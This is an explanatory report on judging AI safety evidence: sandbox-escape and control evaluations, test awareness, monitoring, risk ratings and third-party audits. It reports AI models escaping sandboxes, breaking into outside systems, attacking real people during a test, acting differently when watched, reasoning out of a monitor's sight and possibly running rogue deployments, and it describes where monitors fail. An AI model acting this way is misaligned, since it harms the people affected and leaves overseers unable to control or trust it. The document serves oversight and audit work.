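The third assumption, realism, fails most obviously when a company pools runs that it made for other purposes. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. The news site btw.media warned against turning these figures into a failure rate of one in 47,000, because the runs differed in model, configuration, date and the opportunity they gave Claude to do harm. Including runs in which the model had no way out lowers the rate without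 showing how the model behaves when it has one.

### Testing the safeguards

A model can also have a clean record because it never tried to do anything wrong. The supplier's quiet year of email had the same problem. More runs of the same kind won't fix this, so the testers have to ask a different question.

In a capability test of the mail agent, the testers would ask the model to find a second way of sending email and see whether it could. In an alignment test, they would leave a second way of sending email open, give the model ordinary letters to answer, and see whether the model used it. In a control evaluation, they would tell the model to get a forbidden email out however it could, leave all the safeguards running, and count how often an email got out despite them.

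A good result in a control evaluation supports the claim that these safeguards stopped this model's best efforts in this setting. The model doesn't have to be honest or well-meaning for the claim to hold, but it does have to have tried. Testers can check this at least partly by comparing the result with the capability test. If the model finds a way out with the safeguards off but never with them on, the safeguards probably stopped it. If it fails both times, there may have been nothing for the safeguards to stop.

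Testers should also report how often the safeguards interrupt harmless work. A monitor that blocked every action would get a perfect score for stopping harmful ones, but customers would soon turn it off.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, summarises a longer technical report and describes an experiment in which models were told to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program checked their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI identified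 only by the code name DERWENT.

Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs, and the researchers excluded those runs from the 45% figure. The refusals would count in the model's favour in an alignment test, but they are irrelevant to a control evaluation, which tests what happens once a model tries. Counting them as safe outcomes would lower the figure to about 16%, if the model refused as often in the weakest sandbox as it did overall.

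The 45% comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards off, in the weakest of the sandboxes, so it doesn't describe the product. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. It did so at a disadvantage, because it saw only the model's actions. AISI says monitors typically also read the model's written reasoning, where it plans what to do.

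But that extra source of evidence is getting weaker. AISI's researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best of the earlier models. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

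A control evaluation, unlike a crash test, goes out of date as models become more capable. The monitor that missed fewer than 15% of the earlier models' attempts in the weakest sandbox missed three times as many when tested against a more capable model. Last year's result therefore doesn't show that a developer's safeguards would work against a newer model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar tests, in which the company asks pre-release models to escape from the software that isolates them so that its engineers can find and patch weak points. When Anthropic reviewed tests it had run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had made use of several mistakes in how people had set up the sandboxes, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Engineers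 fix flaws in sandbox software and mistakes in its setup differently, but the difference probably won't matter to a customer whose files the agent has read.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's best-known recent result concerns what a model does in a faulty sandbox when nobody has told it to escape. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November 2026, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, and 39% for Mythos 5, the June model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that there were more than 1,800 scenarios and that the rate for Sonnet 5.5 was 5.1%.

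Of the 1,800 scenarios, 39% is about 700 and 3.1% is about 56. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the newer model behaved differently in this test. A few dozen scenarios would have been enough to show the difference.

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 amounts to about four scenarios out of 1,800, which is well within the range of chance. To see how many runs it would take to separate them, a tester first decides how often to accept being wrong. The usual choices are 95% confidence, meaning a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs per model is then about

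*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first bracket depends on the chosen confidence and power. With 3.1% and 3.3%, the formula gives a little over 121,000 runs for each model, about 67 times as many as Anthropic ran. Testing both models on identical scenarios would reduce that number, but the tester would still need about 3,900 in the most favourable case. This result is therefore not a good reason to choose Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5, or to say that the newer model has improved on the older one. The 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, however, is far enough from 3.1% that chance is an unlikely explanation.

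All of this concerns only sampling error. It treats the scenarios as a fair sample of temptations that Anthropic designed, so multiplying 3.1% by the number of people using Claude would not give the number of escapes.

Anthropic's researchers counted more kinds of behaviour in another test, called Siren, and got very different figures. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. The model gets a routine job, such as maintaining a server, in one of 26 sandboxes with a built-in weakness. Something that would make the job easier, such as a file or a password, is just outside. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. A second, sturdier sandbox surrounds the first so that the test can't affect real systems.

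*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the researchers counted separately how often models reached outside, used what was there, and used it without any reasonable claim to permission. They call the last of these misaligned use. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

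A company could truthfully say that a group of models left the sandbox in almost a third of cases, or that the same models misused what they found in fewer than one in 50. The higher figure is relevant to a claim about containment, because the sandbox is supposed to hold whatever the model would do outside it. For a claim about alignment, the lower figure is fairer, since a model that gets out, realises it shouldn't be there and goes back has behaved rather well.

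Anthropic then tried to reduce these rates. Faisal reports that describing the sandbox and its rules in the system prompt made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule was to stop and say so when a task needed something the model didn't have. Researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and used Anthropic's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. With all these measures combined, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero for five of the six models.

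The formula is designed for results like those zeros. Siren has about 1,700 scenarios, and if the researchers ran them all, zero failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.18%. But the scenarios are variations on 26 sandboxes. In the worst case, if a model's behaviour depended entirely on which sandbox it was in, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the bound would be 11%. The right bound is presumably somewhere between the two, but we can't calculate it from the percentages alone.

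The written rules and the reporting tool help only if the model cooperates, like the stop button that sends the mail agent a message asking it to stop. Auto mode is closer to the button that cuts off the mail server, since it checks an action whether or not the model cooperates. Containment matters most when a model ignores the rules, so Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any wall is a poor principle for it, though it may hold for models that are mostly cooperative, as these seem to be. According to 杨, Anthropic itself says that the measures are no substitute for setting up the sandbox correctly and fixing its faults, and that the rates are not probabilities of harm in real use.

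The company isn't sure why its newer models do better. Its researchers suspect that training data with examples of respecting boundaries helped, as did practice in environments that enforced those boundaries, but they haven't ruled out other causes.

### When the model suspects a test

A model has test awareness when it recognizes that it may be in a test. MIRI raised the problem that such a model may behave well in order to pass. AISI reported in December 2026 that, in its testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

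If the model suspected a test in 96% of the 3,000 clean runs, only 120 runs would show what it does when it suspects nothing. Under the strictest interpretation, which discards all the other runs, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%.

That reading is too harsh as a general rule. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it can conclude that without changing its behaviour. A model that often wonders about tests may also do so while working for real customers. If it wonders equally often in both situations, and behaves well because of it, test results may be quite a good guide to how it behaves in use. They become less reliable the more the model can tell the two situations apart and acts differently in them. AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as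 凤凰网 reported.

Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and not always voiced. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model voiced suspicions that it was being tested significantly more than its predecessors had. Mythos 5.2 voiced them more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

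A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so Anthropic also examines models' internal activity. An investigator reviews transcripts of an automated audit using interpretability tools, which translate some of that activity into a form people can read. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

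AISI's 96% is how often the thought came up in AISI's own set of tests, while Anthropic's 43% is how often the thought seemed to make a difference, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say what the difference was. The awareness might have turned a bad action into a good one, or merely led the model to remark that the scenario looked artificial. For someone deciding how far to trust the audit, the direction and size of the effect matter more than how common it is. This objection seems too obvious for Anthropic to have missed. The effect is hard to measure, because a researcher needs a version of each test that the model takes for a real situation.

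Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Otherwise a developer could keep all the good results and discount every bad one on the grounds that the model knew it was a test.

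Newer models behaved better in the same situation, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training could have improved, or the newer models could be better at recognising a test. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Either would lower the number, so repeating the test can't show which explanation is right.

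### How developers respond

OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. One response is to make the tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or implausible replies from a tool can reveal a test, so developers need to get such details right. This helps, but the models are improving too, and it is hard to build a realistic test of something dangerous without making the test itself dangerous.

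Anthropic also tries to make test awareness harmless. In its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to act, it tells the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training Claude to do this worked perfectly, test awareness wouldn't matter, but Anthropic has to compare the model's behaviour in and out of tests to find out whether it worked. cheema found that this measurement was missing.

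The most promising response is to monitor the model in use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, and the large volume of work gives rare failures a chance to show up. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the company found no sign of the model pursuing a goal of its own or deliberately underperforming.

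At a million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 such actions daily, and the figure covers only what the monitor caught. AISI calls its own count of models cheating in tests a lower bound, even though it checked its detector against examples that people had found by hand. A company that reports a failure rate from monitoring should say what share of planted failures the monitor missed. If it misses half, the true rate is about double the reported one.

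AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The institute still considers monitoring useful, and it is hard to see what would replace it. Unless the monitor can block an action first, however, monitoring a system in use finds failures only after they have happened, which is tolerable for a badly worded email but much less so for a deleted database.

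Interpretability tools might eventually get around the problem of test awareness, because they read a model's internal activity and don't have to rely on what it writes or does. But these tools may be wrong. The ones that produced Anthropic's 43% figure could have missed cases where Mythos 5.2 suspected a test, or detected suspicion where there was none.

### From test results to a risk rating

A company eventually has to use this evidence to decide whether to release the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its reasoning as a series of claims, much like a safety case. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing. Anthropic bases this partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests.

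If such misalignment existed after all, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. This is the closest the argument comes to a claim of control. The company is fairly confident that Claude won't try to cause a disaster, but noticeably less confident that it could stop Claude if it did. It lists as a limitation that Claude may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, which would weaken the evidence for alignment and make safety depend more on the safeguards.

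Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but objects to how the company reaches its ratings in general: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks the decisions are mostly good, but complains that readers often can't tell what result would have led to a different one. In the section on biological weapons, for instance, he asks what score would have crossed the next threshold.

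The same question applies to the sandbox tests. If Mythos 5.2 had used outside credentials in 10% of scenarios, would Anthropic have delayed the release, added safeguards or gone ahead? A company can answer that before it runs the test by publishing the limit, the number of runs and what it will do if the model exceeds the limit. This takes very little effort and stops anyone from choosing the limit after seeing the result.

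## What can a third-party audit establish?

Even when a developer publishes its limits before testing its own system, outsiders have to trust that it ran the test it described and reported everything it found. An audit can replace some of this trust with evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information.

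An auditor checks whether a company's statements are true and whether its practices are good enough. If the company says that one engineer is on call at night to halt its agents, an auditor might confirm this and still call the arrangement inadequate.

Other outside checks fall well short of an audit. In a paid test, a company hires a laboratory to run agreed tests on a model the company supplies. The results may be accurate, but the company chooses what to test and may be free to withhold the results. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Contracts were usually confidential, and developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used.

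In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could use these findings to fix the systems. Outsiders learn that the vulnerabilities existed, but not how many remain or what the tester would have found in systems the exercise didn't cover.

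Published scores rank companies against one another, which audits rarely do. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the European company Mistral received failing grades. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. A company can get credit for these good practices even if the tests go badly.

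### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope, meaning the claims, systems and period it covers. If the scope is badly chosen, the findings can be accurate about the part examined but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The auditor may examine a public chatbot while the company uses a riskier model internally, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when an agent combines harmless steps into a harmful action. And a product's safeguards don't help if a thief can copy the model's weights from the training computers and run the model without them.

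The auditor needs access to models, documents and staff. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company, as auditors in other industries already do.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, illustrates the later steps. It examines the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR reports that its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public can't see. Because Anthropic supplied this material, METR was better able to judge the company's reasoning than to notice whether the company had left something out.

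The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft findings and supply missing context, but not to negotiate the conclusion. A persistent company can present an attempt to negotiate as a correction or added context, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document what the company said and how they dealt with it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It set out the differences in an appendix, so readers can see what METR thought before and after the changes.

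The published opinion should state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasons. The company's board and executives would receive the full report, but the public might get only a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

An auditor's opinion, like a control claim, should expire when the system changes materially. The auditor should flag or downgrade it until someone has reviewed the system again. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, its releases and incidents as they happen, and the behaviour of its live systems continuously. METR promised to update its review again if Anthropic's final changes materially affected METR's opinion.

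### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, and readers need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, including the model's written reasoning, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
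| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; about $1 million or more | Some view of the models' internals; samples of logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
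| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, checks on computer hardware and inspections at short notice | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or knows of a hidden flaw in the cryptography |

Suppose a developer claims that, for the next 90 days, its duty engineers can halt any AI agent working inside the company within ten minutes, even if the agent tries to keep running. The claim allows at most one late stop in 1,000 attempts. (The figures are invented.) The hardest part to verify is that the claim holds for every agent.

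An AAL-1 auditor could pick one agent, tell it to keep going, and watch the engineers stop it 200 times. If every stop were on time, the auditor could say that the procedure worked on this agent, though 200 stops are too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000. The auditor would also be relying on the company to say what other agents exist.

At AAL-2 the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own stop tests, read the records of past incidents, interview the night staff, and check that the tested agents were the ones in use. A good result would show that the company follows its procedure in the areas the auditor sampled, and would rule out a good deal of sloppiness. But the auditor could easily miss a research team's experimental agent if nobody had put it on the list.

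An AAL-3 auditor would try to complete the list independently by monitoring every deployment and accounting for the company's computing power. A large group of undeclared agents would show up as unexplained use. An auditor who found no unexplained use could conclude that the claim very probably holds for the whole company, though a handful of agents might use too little computing power to notice.

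AAL-4 is for people who think the company would cheat if it could. Several audit teams, selected independently of one another, would inspect data centres without warning, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could then rule out exceptions to the company's claim, even ones that executives had tried to hide. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

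The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, so a company audited at a high level isn't necessarily safe. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, who might be ready for it by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but might become so in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in recommending more audits. They acknowledge, however, that at AAL-1 and AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not lying. Such an audit is therefore much more useful to someone who doubts an executive's competence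 than to someone who doubts the executive's honesty.

### What outside assessors have done

The most ambitious assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers 16 February to 16 March and was published on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR called it a pilot and limited it to AI agents that developers use for their own work. METR considered the risk that these agents might intentionally cause harm inside the company.

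The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. In its posts about the report, METR (2026) grouped six key findings under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. Opportunity matters most for a control claim, because safeguards are supposed to work even when an agent has both means and motive.

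METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mainly concluded that agents inside these four companies were plausibly able to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work on their own and no person knows about it, and plausibly had a reason to. This is weaker than catching an agent doing it, but it still counts against any developer's claim that it can halt every agent on its premises, since engineers can't halt an agent they don't know about. METR published this conclusion with the four companies' cooperation, even though it was unflattering to them.

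METR's terms of publication are worth copying. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which pieces of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. No company had editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else that was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but because of that statement they don't have to rely on the companies to have released the most damaging evidence.

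The report probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It went beyond a single system and drew on internal evidence from four companies, but it covered only one month, and the companies chose whether to take part. METR calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, and nothing else published by then seems to have had comparable scope. It still aged quickly, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 three weeks after it appeared.

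Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues note that this testing found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither needs a developer's fee. AISI published the 45% escape figure for Mythos 5.2, which suggests that such bodies can also release results that are awkward for developers. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or move fast enough to do most of the auditing, and prefer private auditors under public supervision.

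Testing just before release also comes too late for some purposes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its public release. Apollo says the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and a tester with access only to the model can't check those.

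The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a report on third-party assessment in August 2025. Brundage and colleagues list the Forum's initial best practices among several promising but early developments. OpenAI went further in September 2026, naming four areas it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for how they should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication.

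A delay is sensible, and common among security researchers, if the finding is a security hole that criminals could use. After the delay, the report should describe both the original fault and the repair, because a customer deciding how far to trust the company needs to know how many faults it relied on an outsider to find. It is also odd for a company to tell its examiners what to examine. OpenAI knows where its systems are complicated, and its list may be a good one, but an auditor should be able to add to it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something worrying.

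### Who pays the auditor?

In most of these arrangements, the company selects the auditor and agrees the scope. It may also pay for the audit and have some say over what is published. Unless a law requires an audit, the company can decline to have one. An auditor who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. A non-profit that charges nothing has a similar problem, because a developer can withdraw its access to models. METR, for example, needs model access and free usage for much of its research, and the companies it works with have provided both.

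Financial auditing has the same weakness and a much longer record. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the American energy company Enron and approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, it had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting, so Andersen could have lost both fees by challenging the accounts.

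Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but it is a poor example because its $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The partners who handled the account had far more to lose than the firm did. Elsewhere, auditors often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the limit for one client. Andersen was well within that limit, but an AI auditor would probably exceed it. If its only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees, each would supply 20% of its income. A limit on fees is worth having, but the Enron case suggests that the individuals who do the audit need checking as well as the firm.

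Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's board, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and can bar firms that do it badly. Listed companies fund the Oversight Board through a compulsory fee, so none of them can punish it by taking their business elsewhere. But they still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest have persisted, and that auditors can follow every procedure and miss the larger problem. There is also an "expectations gap" between the public, which thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who do not promise this.

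The paper proposes a similar oversight board for AI auditors, with members appointed by several governments so that no single government can capture it. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit and would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

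Progress has been slow. In September Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay for this itself, though it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the arrangement would still fail the independence requirements for AAL-3, which say the money must come from someone other than the audited company. Accenture also has a conflict of interest, as Andersen did, because its main business involves helping other organisations deploy AI and it benefits when they feel comfortable doing so.

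### Evaluators inside the company

To address the problem of access, Dario Amodei asked every frontier developer in September 2026 to embed a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made them one of five elements of a proposed law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a cool response to his proposals outside Anthropic, so for now the companies decide how much evaluators can see.

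An evaluator who works in the building for months has an advantage over a visiting auditor, because they can see how the duty engineers behave at three in the morning and may hear over lunch about an agent that isn't on the list. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can watch models develop during training and follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them. It also says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

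On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both press accounts can be true if Anthropic can remove details but cannot stop METR from giving its overall verdict. In that case, how far outsiders can rely on the published results depends largely on whether METR may say that something important is missing, as it could in the Frontier Risk Report.

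On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The group appears to have been METR. If so, it is an encouraging early sign that METR published a finding embarrassing to its host within three weeks of the announcement.

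*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already argued that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away.

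The complaint about authority seems to me the strongest of these, and it can't be fixed by choosing better evaluators.

Anthropic could give up the right to end the arrangement early, or a law could remove that right. Social ties are harder to avoid, because most people who understand frontier models have worked with someone at a company that builds them. Disclosing those ties, as METR did, at least lets readers take them into account.

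OpenAI began its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge.

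Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This partly makes up for the restricted access, because readers can find out what Apollo was unable to examine.

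Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators publicly try to verify or falsify each one. This would suit control claims well if the developer makes them specific enough to be proved false. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

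### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough for about 400 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price. Smaller developers would find the cost harder to bear. If audits stay voluntary, careful companies will pay for something careless ones can skip, which is why Brundage and colleagues want the whole industry to take part.

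Secrecy is a more serious concern. Every auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them or lose a laptop, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work on site with company equipment, or by splitting the most sensitive material among different members of the team. Anthropic argues that the need for secrecy is a reason to use evaluators. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

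The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. METR alone has assessed four companies for its risk report, placed a team at Anthropic, joined OpenAI's pilot and run an investigation at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and pairing large professional firms with small specialist ones. They also worry that auditors might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued if an honest report made a developer's share price fall. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices, limited so that someone remains liable if the system causes harm.

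## What can be checked without taking the company's word?

Even after a careful audit, outsiders usually have to trust a company on four points: that testers examined the same model customers use, that its safeguards are switched on, that the logs are complete, and that the company hasn't withheld unfavourable results. Embedded evaluators may be able to investigate all four, but few customers will ever have access to one, and an auditor at AAL-1 also takes most of this on trust. Cryptography, statistics and employment law each let outsiders check some of it without relying on the company's honesty.

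### Is it the same model?

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, even a slight change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor can publish the hash of the model they tested without revealing anything useful about its weights, and anyone with a copy of a model can then check whether it is the same one.

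Checking a model file against a published hash works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Customers of Claude or GPT don't have the file. They send text to the company's computers through an API (an interface for programs) and get text back, so the company could publish the right hash and run a different model.

Hardware attestation is meant to close that gap. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. When a program loads, the hardware computes its hash. For each request, the hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a second hash, computed from the request and response. The owner can't forge the signature because the signing key belongs to the chip maker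 or cloud provider. The user checks the signature, compares the program's hash with the published one, and confirms that the second hash matches the exchange.

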